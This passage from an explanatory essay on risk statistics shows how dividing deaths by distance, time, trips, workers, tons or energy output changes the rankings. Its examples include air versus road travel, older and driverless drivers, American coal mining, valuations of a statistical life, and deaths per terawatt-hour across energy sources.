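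In his reply, Thorstad accepted that a constant rate poorly represents risks that vary widely between centuries. But he asked why the rate should fall if technology drives the risk and is advancing rapidly. He wrote that assigning a probability to a safer future is not an argument for expecting one.

*Extinction risk and longtermism* offers some reasons why extinction risk may not keep adding up over the centuries, including space settlement and a benign superintelligence that might neutralise other threats. It also quotes Talbot Page's remark that for some suspected hazards "there is only one 'trial'". For example, if superintelligent AI turns out to be impossible, the risk from it doesn't grow as centuries pass. The essay puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10 percent, a figure its author called a subjective judgement in the comments.

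Despite these replies, Thorstad is right that a cut in this century's risk is not the same as an equal cut in cumulative risk. But his conclusion about the value of cutting this century's risk depends on Q. Even if Q is only 1 percent, a cut of one in 100 million this century is worth a million lives in Bostrom's scenario, and we cannot tell from the record of past centuries whether Q is 1 percent or practically zero.

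## Travel statistics per kilometre, per hour and per trip

Unlike the risk of human extinction, travel risk can be estimated from records of past deaths. Transport departments have counted these deaths for decades, and can divide them by estimates of how often, how long and how far people travelled. The ranking of travel modes still depends on the denominator, as these British figures from the 1990s show.

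| Mode of travel | Deaths per billion km | Deaths per billion hours | Deaths per billion journeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air | 0.05 | 30.8 | 117 |
| Bus | 0.4 | 11.1 | 4.3 |
| Rail | 0.6 | 30 | 20 |
| Van | 1.2 | 60 | 20 |
| Water | 2.6 | 50 | 90 |
| Car | 3.1 | 130 | 40 |
| Bicycle | 44.6 | 550 | 170 |
| Foot | 54.2 | 220 | 40 |
| Motorcycle | 108.9 | 4,840 | 1,640 |

The table comes from an article by Roger Ford in the October 2000 issue of *Modern Railways*, which drew on a survey by the British transport department. Later copies label the data 1990–2000, although an article published that October can't have covered all of 2000. The car figure of 3.1 deaths per billion km matches the official rate for 1996 in *Travel safety statistics* in Hansard, the record of Parliament. The motorcycle and bicycle figures don't match that year's, so the exact period is uncertain.

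Flying was the safest mode per kilometre, the third safest per hour, after buses and trains, and the third most dangerous per journey. It ranked worse per journey because flights were so long. Dividing the rate per journey by the rate per kilometre gives an average length of 2,340 km for a flight and 13 km for a car journey. Driving was 62 times as dangerous as flying per kilometre, but the average flight was about 180 times as long as the average car journey, so it was about three times as dangerous. Planes were also about 15 times as fast as cars, so driving was only four times as dangerous as flying per hour.

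Some rankings hold in every column. Motorcycles are always the most dangerous, and buses always safer than cars.

How air travel ranks also depends on which years the analyst picks, because a few crashes account for most of the deaths. In Hansard (2002), a minister put passenger deaths on British airlines at 0 per 100 million journeys in 1998, 6 in 1999 and 4 in 2000. The rate for cars was 4 in all three years. For 1999, the maths magazine Plus gives 0.02 deaths per billion km by air and 2.8 by car. In that year, driving was therefore about 140 times as deadly as flying per kilometre, but flying was 1.5 times as deadly per journey.

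More recent official figures, republished by Parallel Parliament, show 0.0 air deaths per billion passenger km for every year from 2011 to 2021. A rate just under 0.05 would also round to 0.0, and over a flight of 2,340 km it would come to almost 117 deaths per billion journeys, as in the table above. The figures therefore don't establish that flying has become safe per journey.

Analysts also disagree about whose flights to count. In a transport safety report from the RAC Foundation, a British motoring charity, Elliott gave air and rail the same risk of 0.1 deaths per billion kilometres, but put air at 290 deaths per billion trips and rail at 4. Elliott explained that the per-trip figure for air looks high partly because flights are long and partly because it reflects the performance of airlines worldwide.

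Over a lifetime, rail looks worse than flying. What Car?'s *One in 200 chance of dying on the road* reports a leaked government estimate that the average person has a 1 in 65,000 chance of being killed on the railways and a 1 in 7.6 million chance of being killed in an aircraft. For this to agree with the per-journey rates in the 1990s table, people would have to take nearly 700 train journeys for every flight. More likely, the two sets of figures cover different deaths, since "killed on the railways" may include trespassers and staff.

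### Danger at take-off and landing

Deaths per kilometre is not a good guide to the risk of a particular flight, because most of the danger comes near the start and end of the flight rather than building up steadily with distance, as it roughly does on a road. In *Flying and Driving after the September 11 Attacks* (American Scientist, 2003), Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan cited a Boeing study of 7,071 airline deaths worldwide between 1991 and 2000, of which only 5 percent resulted from accidents at cruising altitude.

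Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, found the same pattern in the United States. *Measure for Measure* (Barnett, 2007) reports that of the 15 domestic jet flights that had fatal accidents between 1987 and 2006, only one was cruising when the emergency began. The 15 flights averaged 626 miles, compared with 750 miles for all domestic jet flights. If longer flights were much more dangerous, these flights should have been longer than average. Barnett concluded that flying from Montreal to Vancouver with two stops is roughly three times as risky as flying nonstop, although the distance is almost the same.

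Suppose two airlines each expose a passenger to a 1 in 10 million risk of death per flight. If one flies 500 km routes and the other flies 5,000 km routes, their death rates are 0.2 and 0.02 per billion passenger km. The short-haul airline looks 10 times as dangerous per kilometre, but its passengers face the same risk on each flight. The long-haul airline's extra kilometres are almost all at cruising altitude, where the added risk per kilometre is close to zero.

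Hourly rates have the same weakness. Flight Safety Digest (2000) pointed out that a change in average trip time can alter them for reasons unrelated to safety.

### Barnett's risk per flight and per boarding

Barnett compared nine measures of air safety that were in use in 2007 and preferred the "death risk per flight", also called the Q-statistic. This is the probability that a passenger who picks a flight at random, and then a seat at random, does not survive. If x is the share of passengers killed on each fatal flight, and N is the total number of flights, then:

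Q = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + …) ÷ N

A crash into a mountain that kills everyone aboard adds 1 to the sum, whether the plane is full or a third full. A crash that kills 15 of 250 passengers adds 0.06. A simple count of fatal accidents would treat the two crashes as equal, so it would not reflect the lives saved by good evacuation procedures or fire-resistant cabins.

To check whether the choice of measure made much practical difference, Barnett calculated all nine for US airlines in each year from 1987 to 2006 and correlated the other eight with Q. A correlation of 1 would mean that two measures rose and fell exactly together. Six of the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.57. The two measures that counted all accidents, most of them nonfatal, had correlations of −0.13 and −0.18. Those two are too small to distinguish from zero with only 20 years of data, but they are no evidence that accidents can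 be used as a proxy for deaths. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, domestic US jet accidents more than doubled, while accidents that killed over half the passengers fell by a factor of eight.

Barnett later adopted a simpler measure, deaths per passenger boarding, which he preferred to deaths per flight or per mile because "it literally reflects the fraction of passengers who perished during air journeys", according to Insurance Journal's *Commercial Air Travel Passenger Death Rate Continues to Decline* (2020). This is probably the risk that someone about to fly wants to know.

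The drawback of this change, which Barnett himself had identified in 2007, is that deaths per boarding depend on how full a plane happens to be when it crashes. Suppose two airlines each operate a million flights with an average of 100 passengers, and each loses one plane with everyone aboard. If one plane carried 150 people and the other 50, the airlines have the same Q, but the first has three times as many deaths per boarding. Pooling many crashes over several years reduces the effect of these differences.

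Pooling also prevents a lucky year from dominating the estimate. Barnett (2019) noted in *Airline Safety* that accidents killed seven of the four billion passengers on scheduled flights in 2017. That is about one in 570 million. For 2008–2017 as a whole, the risk was one in 7.9 million boardings.

MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* reports the most recent estimates, by Barnett and Jan Reig Torra. The worldwide risk was one death per 13.7 million boardings in 2018–2022, compared with one per 350,000 in 1968–1977. In 2018–2022, the risk was about one in 80 million in two groups of countries that include the United States, the European Union, China, India and Brazil. In the rest of the world, it was roughly one in 2 million, 36.5 times the risk in the safest group.

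These figures cover accidents and deliberate attacks. Barnett and Reig Torra separately estimated that the spread of Covid-19 on planes led to about 4,760 deaths worldwide between March 2020 and December 2022. Even at four billion boardings a year, a generous figure for a period that includes the pandemic, those deaths alone would amount to one per 4.2 million boardings in 2018–2022, enough to make flying look more dangerous than in the previous decade. But many of the dead were non-passengers who caught the virus from someone infected on a flight, so their deaths don't belong in an estimate of a passenger's risk per boarding.

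The latest annual trend in air safety also depends on which harm is measured. According to AviationPros' *How safe is air travel really*, the airline trade group IATA counted 51 accidents in 2025, down from 54 in 2024, even though airlines flew more. But IATA's measure of fatality risk rose from 0.06 to 0.17 per million flights.

### Flying or driving

A traveller choosing between a plane and a car usually has a fixed destination, so the comparison should cover the whole trip. If the risk of a flight doesn't depend on its length, and the risk of driving rises in proportion to distance, the two are equally dangerous at:

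break-even distance = risk per flight ÷ risk per mile driven

Beyond that distance, flying is safer. The estimates vary enormously, mainly because researchers have used different drivers and different measures of flying.

The usual comparison in the 1980s was 0.6 deaths per billion miles by air against 24 by road. Evans, Frick and Schwing (1990), in *Is It Safer to Fly or Drive?*, objected that the air figure counts passengers killed per passenger mile, whereas the road figure counts everyone killed, including pedestrians, per vehicle mile. The road figure also covers all roads, although people who drive instead of flying mostly use rural interstates, which are safer. And it averages over drivers with very different risks. A drunk, unbelted 18-year-old man in a light car had over 1,000 times the risk of a sober, belted 40-year-old in a heavy one.

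Evans and colleagues found that the 40-year-old was slightly safer driving 600 miles on rural interstates than flying the same distance. Sivak, Weintraub and Flannagan (1991), in *Nonstop Flying Is Safer Than Driving*, replied that the risk of flying depends on the number of take-offs and landings, and that the average airline trip included more than one flight. They estimated the risk of a nonstop flight at about 244 deaths per billion passengers. The 40-year-old's driving risk was 0.804 deaths per billion miles, so the two risks are equal at 303 miles, and flying nonstop is safer on longer trips.

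Ladkin (1997) reviewed the exchange in *To Drive or To Fly* and described a further correction by Barnett, who removed propeller planes from the data because they crashed more often than jets.

| Estimate | Driver | Flight | Break-even distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | Low-risk | Airline trip, including any stops | 602 miles |
| Sivak and colleagues | Low-risk | Nonstop | 303 miles |
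| Barnett, as reported by Ladkin | Low-risk | Nonstop, jets only | About 130 miles |
| Sivak and colleagues | Average | Nonstop | 37 miles |
| Sivak and Flannagan in American Scientist | Average on rural interstates | Nonstop, major airlines | 11 miles |

The first three rows use the same driver, so the fall from 602 to 130 miles comes entirely from how the researchers measured the risk of flying. The last row is Sivak and Flannagan's 2003 estimate of 18 km, based on flights from 1992 to 2001. The estimate counts the 232 passengers killed in the September 11 hijackings. Without those deaths, the break-even distance would be about 8 km.

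Sivak and Flannagan found that driving the length of an average nonstop flight, 1,157 km, was about 65 times as risky as flying it. They calculated that attacks on the scale of September 11 would have had to happen about once a month for 10 years to make the risks equal. Their figures leave out the drive to the airport and the local roads at either end of a long drive, whose risks they thought would roughly cancel out.

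Researchers at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University published an American comparison in 2026. AviationPros gives their death rate for cars and other light vehicles as 6.9 per billion miles, and Avgeekery's *Embry-Riddle Aviation Safety Study Puts Viral Flying Fears Into Perspective* gives their risk of flying as one death per 97 million boardings. Dividing the risk per boarding by the death rate per mile gives a break-even distance of 1.5 miles, the length of a drive on average roads, rather than the safest ones, that carries the same risk as one boarding. On these figures, the British reversal between planes and cars holds only for drives shorter than that.

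Robert Sumwalt, who heads the university's aviation safety centre, said airline travel was the safest mode on every metric considered. Yet the study's rate for buses was 9.9 deaths per 100 billion miles. At that rate, a bus trip of less than about 100 miles is safer than boarding a flight. Boeing helps fund the centre, but the university said the company took no part in the study.

A break-even distance also depends on which group of flights is averaged. Ladkin imagined two airlines, one with a death rate of 1 in 50,000 passengers over a decade and the other with 1 in 200,000. Their combined rate is 1 in 100,000. A passenger who knows only that the travel agent uses both airlines would cite the combined rate. On learning which airline the ticket was for, the passenger would halve or double that figure, although the flight itself had not changed.

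### Walking, cycling and driving

In the British table, walking is slightly more dangerous than cycling per kilometre, but cycling is 2.5 times as dangerous as walking per hour and more than four times as dangerous per journey.

Deaths from head injuries in England show a similar reversal. The UK Data Service's *Using data from the National Travel Survey to compare road travel deaths* divides these deaths by the distances that people aged 17 and over reported travelling.

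| Fatal head injuries per billion km | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 23 | 10 |
| Cyclists | 11 | 9 |
| Drivers | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Per kilometre travelled, men were about twice as likely to die of a head injury on foot as on a bicycle, while the rates for women were almost equal. Per hour, the rate was slightly higher for cyclists than for pedestrians, because a cyclist covers about three times the distance in the same time. The per-kilometre rate is more useful for deciding how to get to work, and the hourly rate for deciding how to spend an hour outdoors.

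These rates include only harm to the traveller. A driver who takes up cycling may face more danger but pose less to other people, and someone choosing a transport policy would want to count both.

### Older drivers and low mileage

Older drivers tend to look safe in crash rates per licence but dangerous in rates per kilometre. One explanation, from Janke's argument about low-mileage groups, is that people who drive little have more crashes per kilometre at any age, and many older people drive little. Researchers call this "low-mileage bias".

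Suppose drivers who cover 2,000 km a year have 20 crashes per million km, and those who cover 15,000 km have 5, regardless of age. If older drivers are more likely to be in the low-mileage group, the totals could look like this.

| | Middle-aged drivers | Older drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Share who drive 2,000 km a year | 10% | 60% |
| Share who drive 15,000 km a year | 90% | 40% |
| Crashes per 1,000 drivers per year | 72 | 54 |
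| Crashes per million km | 5.2 | 7.5 |

Older drivers have a quarter fewer crashes per licence than younger drivers, but 44 percent more per kilometre. Comparing older and younger people who drive similar distances tests for low-mileage bias, and in that comparison age makes no difference to the crash rate.

That test depends on the accuracy of the mileage data, which often come from drivers' own estimates. Suppose two people each drive 10,000 km a year and have the same number of crashes, but one reports 5,000 km and the other 20,000. The first seems to have four times as many crashes per kilometre. Underestimating mileage both moves a driver into the low-mileage group and inflates the driver's crash rate, so such errors can create the appearance of low-mileage bias.

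Even with accurate mileage data, it matters why people drive little. Some stay on busy local streets because their errands are there, while others cut back because their eyesight is failing. For drivers with failing eyesight, low mileage is a sign of higher risk, so adjusting for it would hide part of the risk the analyst is trying to measure.

Older drivers' high death rate per kilometre also partly reflects frailty, because an older person is more likely to die in a given collision. A licensing authority that wants to protect other road users should count only the other people whom older drivers injure or kill. To decide whether to withdraw licences, it also needs the rate per licence, which shows how much harm each withdrawal could prevent.

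### Driverless cars

Companies that run driverless taxis compare their crashes per million miles with a benchmark for human drivers. The benchmark has to reflect the mix of roads the taxis use. Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million miles on freeways and four on city streets, and drive equally on both, for an average of 2.5. A driverless fleet that does 90 percent of its miles on city streets and has 3.2 injury crashes per million miles looks worse than human drivers. But human drivers would have 3.7 on the same mix of roads, so the fleet is safer. Goodall's adjustment for road type corrects the opposite error, which can make partly automated cars look too safe.

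The comparison must also count the same kinds of crashes for the fleet and for human drivers. A company's sensors can record every scrape, whereas human drivers often settle minor collisions without telling the police. Comparing all of the fleet's contacts with police-reported human crashes would make the fleet look more dangerous than it is. Serious crashes are less likely to go unreported, but there are fewer of them to compare.

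Deaths are so rare per mile that comparing a self-driving fleet with human drivers takes hundreds of millions of miles. At the 2023 American rate of 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 5 percent chance of covering 238 million miles without a death. A fleet therefore needs at least that many death-free miles to show with 95 percent confidence that it is safer. Showing a 20 percent improvement would take around 5 billion miles.

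Analysts can reach conclusions sooner by counting injuries or airbag deployments instead of deaths, but they then have to assume that deaths would fall too. Airline data give a reason for caution about that assumption. Barnett reported that between 1990 and 1996, major US airlines with more nonfatal accidents tended to have lower passenger death rates. Cars may well be different, since road crashes are far more common and less varied, but only evidence from cars can show whether they are.

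The comparison also depends on which human drivers set the benchmark. In the 1991 estimates by Sivak and colleagues, the break-even distance was eight times as long for the low-risk driver as for the average one, so the average driver was about eight times as likely to be killed per mile on the same roads. If that ratio still held, a driverless car with 80 percent fewer deaths per mile than the average driver would be much safer than driving for most people, but more dangerous for a sober, belted 40-year-old in a heavy car.

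Matching roads, places and types of crash makes the comparison between driverless and human-driven cars fairer, but it does not make it an experiment. Companies choose where their cars operate and may suspend service in bad weather, so their records contain little data on the conditions they avoid. They also update the software, so a rate pooled over several years mixes the performance of different versions. Randomly assigning similar trips to driverless and human-driven taxis would remove many of these differences, though comparing deaths would still take hundreds of millions of miles.

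## Work and energy statistics per worker, per hour and per unit of output

An analyst can divide worker deaths in mines, factories and power stations by the number of workers, by the hours they worked, or by the tons or kilowatt-hours they produced for other people to use. Most travel statistics lack this last denominator. When machines replace workers, deaths per ton can fall while deaths per worker rise.

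### American coal mining from 1950 to 1970

The standard example comes from Edmund Crouch and Richard Wilson's *Risk/Benefit Analysis* (1982), which shows that accidental deaths in American coal mines fell per million tons of coal between 1950 and 1970 but rose per thousand miners. Laird's *Risk Assessment and Occupational Health* gives the figures. Deaths per million tons went from 1.15 to 0.42 and deaths per thousand miners from 1.33 to 1.81, as the workforce shrank from 483,000 to 144,000 and output grew from 516 million to 603 million tons.

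Laird's figures for 1950 are slightly inconsistent. His rate of 1.15 deaths per million tons implies 593 deaths for 516 million tons, but his rate of 1.33 deaths per thousand miners implies 642 deaths among 483,000 miners. The US Mine Safety and Health Administration's *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025* gives the official count as 643. The discrepancy comes from anthracite, a hard coal. The US Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2011* puts 1950 output at 560.4 million tons with anthracite and 516.3 million without. Laird's rate per million tons fits the larger total, but the output he quoted is the smaller one. His 603 million tons for 1970 also leaves out anthracite. With anthracite included, output rose by 9 percent rather than 17, which doesn't affect the reversal.

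| Measure | 1950 | 1970 | Change | 1951 | 1969 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 643 | 260 | Down 60% | 785 | 203 | Down 74% |
| Deaths per million tons | 1.15 | 0.42 | Down 63% | 1.36 | 0.36 | Down 74% |
| Deaths per thousand miners | 1.33 | 1.80 | Up 35% | 1.78 | 1.52 | Down 14% |

In 1950, mining was 2.7 times as deadly per ton as in 1970, but less deadly per miner, because each ton took 3.7 times as many miners. According to Laird, new technology let the mines keep up production with far fewer people. The number of deaths fell mainly because 70 percent of the jobs disappeared.

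The last three columns, which use the 1951 output in EIA's *Annual Coal Report 2022*, show that the rise per miner depends on the choice of years. It becomes a fall if the comparison starts a year later and ends a year earlier. The 1970 figure also depends heavily on one disaster, which killed 38 men on 30 December, according to the official report *IC 8613 Injury Experience In Coal Mining, 1970* (Moyer, 1973). Had it happened two days later, it would have counted towards 1971, and the 1970 rate would have been 1.54 per thousand.

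Pooling several years gives a steadier comparison. There were 1.44 deaths per thousand miners a year in 1950–1954 and 1.76 in 1966–1970, an increase of 22 percent. The reversal therefore still appears, although the increase is smaller than between Laird's two end years.

Rates per miner don't account for how many hours miners worked. By Moyer's count, miners worked 260.2 million hours in 1970, about 1,800 each, and 1.00 died per million hours. If they also averaged 1,800 hours in 1950, the death rate that year was 0.74 per million hours, and the risk per hour rose by 35 percent between 1950 and 1970. If they averaged less than about 1,330 hours in 1950, the risk per hour fell.

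The increase also depends on which harm the analyst counts. The National Mining Association (2024) lists 37,907 fatal and nonfatal coal mining injuries for 1950 and 11,812 for 1970. The rate rose only 4 percent, from 78 per thousand miners to 82.

Crouch and Wilson thought that deaths per ton suited a country that needs a given amount of coal, and that deaths per worker might matter more to a labour leader. Laird disputed that their interests divide this way. For someone deciding whether to become a miner in 1970, the falling rate per ton was no evidence that the job had become safer.

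### Coal mining in other places and later years

The same reversal can occur between countries. In Hansard (1950), a minister put deaths in British mines in 1949 at 0.61 per thousand workers. The American rate for coal that year was 1.21, about twice as high. If the average American miner produced more than twice as much coal as the average British miner, American mining had fewer deaths per ton. An American government circular, *IC 7485 Safety in the Mining Industry*, described it as somewhat reassuring that American mines produced four to five times as much coal per worker per day as at least some European mines. It also cautioned that accident records and mining conditions differed between countries, so even the comparison per worker is rough.

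More recently, the American rates have moved in the opposite direction. According to MSHA, 24 coal miners died in the 2004 fiscal year and 24 in 2012. The death rate fell by 25 percent per miner and 24 percent per hour, but rose by 5 percent per ton. The mines employed more people and produced slightly less coal, so annual output per miner dropped from about 10,200 tons to 7,300. An analyst who used only the rate per ton would conclude that safety had got worse.

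Output per worker can fall partly because more labour goes into safety. Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, studied American mines after a disaster, meaning an accident with at least five deaths, at another mine in the same state. They estimated that in the second year after the disaster, deaths per hour were 80 percent lower, less severe accidents per hour were 18 percent lower, and coal output per hour was 11 percent lower. They suggested that a nearby disaster makes the consequences of future accidents worse for a mine, for instance through public outrage, so managers move labour from production to safety.

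Dividing by tons hides some of that improvement. If accidents per hour fall by 18 percent and output per hour falls by 11 percent, accidents per ton fall by only 8 percent (0.82 ÷ 0.89 = 0.92). A regulator who judged mines by accidents per ton would see less than half of the reduction in accidents per hour. The per-ton rate would still be better for predicting how many accidents to expect from mining a fixed amount of coal, because mining it would now take more hours underground.

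When deaths are this rare, the choice between calendar and fiscal year can matter more than the choice of denominator. MSHA's tables give 8 coal deaths for calendar year 2025 but 5 for the fiscal year, which ends in September.

### Deaths per hour as a common scale

Deaths per ton of coal can't be used to compare mining with logging or driving, but deaths per hour can, because all three take time. The engineer Chauncey Starr used deaths per person-hour of exposure as a common scale in "Social Benefit versus Technological Risk", a 1969 article in *Science*. He wanted to use the risks society already tolerates to infer how much risk it accepts. He plotted the hourly risk of activities such as flying, driving and hunting against the benefit to each participant, in dollars a year. He concluded that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones that bring the same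 benefit, and that the accepted risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit.

Starr's graph plotted risk per hour against benefit per year. If hunters spent twice as long in the woods, and their deaths and yearly benefit both doubled, their risk per hour would stay the same. Hunting would therefore move along the graph even though hunters were still trading risk for benefit at the same rate. Harry Otway and Jerry Cohen reanalysed Starr's data in 1975 and found that his mathematical relationships were very sensitive to the assumptions and to how the data were handled. Their finding weakens Starr's conclusions about what people accept, but it is not an objection to measuring risk per hour.

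Chemical engineers use a similar scale, the fatal accident rate, which is the number of deaths per 100 million hours of exposure. A thousand people work that many hours in total if each works 2,500 hours a year for 40 years, so the rate is roughly the number of deaths from workplace accidents to expect among 1,000 people over their careers. Safety engineers usually quoted a rate of about 4 for the British chemical industry of the 1970s.

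American mining statistics can be compared with only a change of units. According to MSHA, the standard base from 1931 to 1977 was a million employee-hours. The agency now uses 200,000 hours, about what 100 full-time employees work in a year. The table below converts those rates, and some figures for other activities, to the same scale.

| Activity | Deaths per 100 million hours |
|---|---|
| Motorcycling, Britain, 1990s | 484 |
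| Swimming, United States, 1980s | 220 |
| Coal mining, United States, 1970 | 100 |
| Logging, United States, 2012 | 64 |
| Car travel, Britain, 1990s | 13 |
| Coal mining, United States, fiscal years 2021–2025 | 8 |
| Chemical industry, Britain, 1970s | About 4 |
| Rail travel, Britain, 1990s | 3 |

The logging rate comes from occupational figures that Gowrisankaran and colleagues quote, and is based on a full-time year of 2,000 hours. The travel rates come from the *Modern Railways* table, and the swimming rate depends on Morrall's assumption of 10 hours a year.

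At the recent coal mining rate of 8 deaths per 100 million hours, someone who works 1,800 hours a year has a 1 in 7,000 chance of dying from the job in that year. Someone exposed to the same hourly risk at home, day and night, would have a chance of about 1 in 1,400. An hourly rate that seems modest by industrial standards can therefore mean a large annual risk when exposure is continuous.

Fatal accident rates also leave out deaths from disease, so they are better suited to measuring the danger of explosions and falls than the danger of jobs that harm workers slowly. A miner who dies of lung disease in retirement doesn't appear in the coal figures, however much dust he breathed at work.

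### When fatal and non-fatal injuries disagree

Non-fatal injuries are far more common than deaths, so differences in their rate show up sooner, but in American construction the states with higher rates of non-fatal injury tended to have lower death rates. *Measuring Workplace Risks across States*, a guest post by John Mendeloff and Wayne Gray on a blog run by CDC, the US public health agency, compared 24 states from 1996 to 2014. It found a correlation of −0.37 between the death rate and the rate of injuries that led to days away from work, restricted duties or a transfer to another job. Georgia's employers reported half Wisconsin's rate of non-fatal injuries, but Georgia's death rate was 2.5 times as high.

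Mendeloff and Gray's explanation is that employers in some states are more likely to suppress injury reports and also tend to be less committed to safety. A sprained back is easier to hide than a death. Compensation rules may also discourage reporting. Reported injury rates were 30 to 40 percent lower where workers had to wait seven days before claiming benefits than where they waited three.

Mendeloff and Gray argued that if deaths and minor injuries had unrelated causes, a plausible alternative explanation, the correlation would be near zero rather than negative. They had also already left out most transport deaths and deaths from violence. Differences in the type of construction might also matter, but the correlation was more strongly negative among specialist trades alone. The evidence is still modest because, with one data point per state, the correlation of −0.37 for the whole period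 falls just short of the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, although the correlations for the two halves, −0.45 and −0.44, pass it. Underreporting fits the pattern, but a comparison between states can't show that it is the cause.

How states rank on safety has mattered in politics. In 1999, opponents of a proposal to make firms set up safety programmes pointed out that California, Washington and Oregon already required them and had more lost-workday injuries than average. But all three states also had death rates well below average.

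The choice of measure also changes how safe coal mining looked in 1968. *IC 8556 Injury Experience In Coal Mining, 1968* (Moyer, 1972) reports fewer non-fatal injuries than in any year since complete records began in 1930. But two disasters killed 87 men that year, and the severity rate was the worst since that series started in 1944. The severity rate combines deaths and injuries as working days lost or charged per million hours.

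### Job risk and the value of a statistical life

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life by comparing workplace death rates with the extra pay that riskier jobs offer. If 10,000 workers each earn $600 more a year for a job expected to kill one more of them each year, together they accept $6 million for one expected death, which is the value of a statistical life. Governments use this value to decide whether safety rules are worth their cost.

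The estimate therefore depends on how the analyst measures each job's risk. Scotton (2013), in *New risk rates, inter-industry differentials and the magnitude of VSL estimates*, built six measures that differed in three respects, all from a single American census of workplace deaths for 2003–2006.

The study used two definitions of a job, each pairing occupations with industries. One paired 22 occupations with 20 industries, which separates more kinds of professional. The other paired 10 occupations with 76 industries, which separates more kinds of factory.

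A researcher comparing death rates with wages must decide whether to include the self-employed. They made up about 7 percent of the workforce but 21 percent of the deaths, so their risk per person was about 3.5 times that of everyone else. The wage data exclude them because they don't negotiate pay with an employer. Including their deaths can therefore give an employed electrician a risk figure that partly reflects the dangers of working alone.

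The last choice was whether to take the denominator from a household survey, which counts each worker once, in their main job, or from a survey of employers, which counts a person with two jobs twice.

These choices alone moved the estimated value of a statistical life from $8 million to $18 million, according to Scotton's abstract, though her introduction gives the lower end as $11 million. The average risk across her sample of workers differed by at most 20 percent between the six measures, which hardly explains such a wide range. How each measure distributes the risk among jobs matters more, because the method compares the pay of workers in safer and more dangerous jobs. Changing the statistical controls for industry and occupation had an even larger effect, giving estimates from about $5 million to over $40 million.

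Valuing an avoided death at $18 million instead of $8 million can change a decision about mine safety. Gowrisankaran and colleagues valued the safety gains after a mining disaster at $1.93 per hour worked, of which $1.69 came from avoided deaths at $6.5 million each. The lost output cost $4.84 per hour. The gains would be worth $2.32 at $8 million per death, less than half the cost, and $4.92 at $18 million, slightly more than the cost. This comparison ignores inflation between the two studies' price years, but it shows that the choice of how to count electricians can determine whether a safety measure in a coal mine appears worthwhile.

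### Inhaber's ranking of energy sources

Deaths per unit of energy extend deaths per ton to power sources that have no common fuel. In 1978 and 1979, the physicist Herbert Inhaber published a ranking of 11 energy systems that put solar and wind power among the more dangerous and nuclear power among the safest. In *Relative Energy Risk*, he later restated his argument that sunlight and wind are dilute, so collecting them takes a great deal of steel, glass and labour. Every ton of material and hour of work carries some risk of accident or disease.

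Inhaber multiplied the risk per hour of each kind of work by the hours needed per unit of energy. He then added up the results for mining, manufacture, construction, transport and maintenance, together with harm to the public from pollution and accidents. To combine deaths with lesser harms, he counted each death as 6,000 lost working days. Natural gas and nuclear power had the lowest totals, and coal and oil the highest. The other seven systems fell in between, and he thought the estimates too uncertain to rank them against one another.

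Two of his assumptions affected renewable sources in particular. He spread the risk of building each system over its lifetime output, using 20 years for wind power and solar heating and 30 for most other systems. If building a wind turbine accounts for nearly all its risk, a turbine that lasts 40 years instead of 20 causes about half as many deaths per unit of energy.

He also counted the risk of conventional back-up electricity, used when there is no sun or wind, as part of the risk of some solar and wind systems. Suppose a wind farm causes 1 death per unit of energy and coal causes 25. If coal supplies a fifth of the combined output, the combination causes 5.8 deaths per unit (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 25), 5 of them from coal. Including the back-up would make wind look more dangerous than a source that causes 3 deaths per unit, even though wind alone is safer.

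John Holdren, an energy researcher at Berkeley, and his colleagues criticized the ranking in 1979. They objected to counting the harm from conventional back-up against renewable sources, and they accused Inhaber of errors and inconsistencies in handling his data. Including or excluding back-up can each be reasonable, depending on the question. A comparison of ways to supply a city around the clock has to include it, provided that the comparison also counts the harm from the power that replaces nuclear and coal plants during shutdowns. An estimate of how many deaths one more wind turbine would cause should leave out the coal that the city would have burned anyway.

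Inhaber accepted that his absolute figures were approximate but thought the relative rankings more reliable. They would be if the errors affected every energy source alike, but errors in the assumed lifetime of a windmill or the need for back-up affect only some sources and can change the rankings. He did try to avoid favouring nuclear power by using the highest published estimates of its risk, which he did not do for other sources.

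### Deaths per terawatt-hour and the Banqiao dam

The most widely quoted modern figures come from Hannah Ritchie's compilation for Our World in Data, a statistics website. They give deaths from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour (a billion kilowatt-hours).

| Energy source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Oil | 18.4 |
| Biomass | 4.6 |
| Natural gas | 2.8 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
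| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

Coal and oil rank highest, as they did for Inhaber, but solar and wind now rank lowest, alongside nuclear power. The gaps between solar, wind and nuclear are too small to support a ranking, because a modest change in the estimates would reverse the order.

Hydropower's position depends almost entirely on the failure of China's Banqiao dam during a typhoon in August 1975, to which the compilation attributes about 171,000 deaths. With these deaths included, hydropower is more than 30 times as deadly as wind, although still less than half as deadly as gas. Its rate would otherwise be about 0.04, the same as wind's.

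The figure should include the disaster even though it was exceptional, because rare failures cause most deaths from dams. But a single event gives a poor estimate of how often such failures happen, and its deaths can't be divided among dams that differ greatly in design and in how many people live downstream. About 26,000 of the deaths are usually attributed to the flood itself and the rest to the famine and disease that followed. Counting only the flood deaths would lower hydropower's rate to about 0.2. Because the dam was used for flood control as well as electricity, an analyst could also reasonably assign only some of the deaths to energy.

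The death rate for coal depends mainly on whose deaths are included. In fiscal years 2021 to 2025, 50 American coal miners died in accidents while the mines produced about 2.8 billion tons. If a ton of coal generates roughly 2 megawatt-hours, that is about 0.01 deaths per terawatt-hour, lower than the figure for solar power. The compilation's rate for coal is over 1,000 times as high, mostly because it includes people who die from breathing polluted air. The two figures come from different countries and periods, but adjusting for that could not plausibly close the gap. A mining company that counted only its own workers' deaths in accidents could truthfully rank coal among the safest sources of energy.

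## Counting deaths or counting years of life lost

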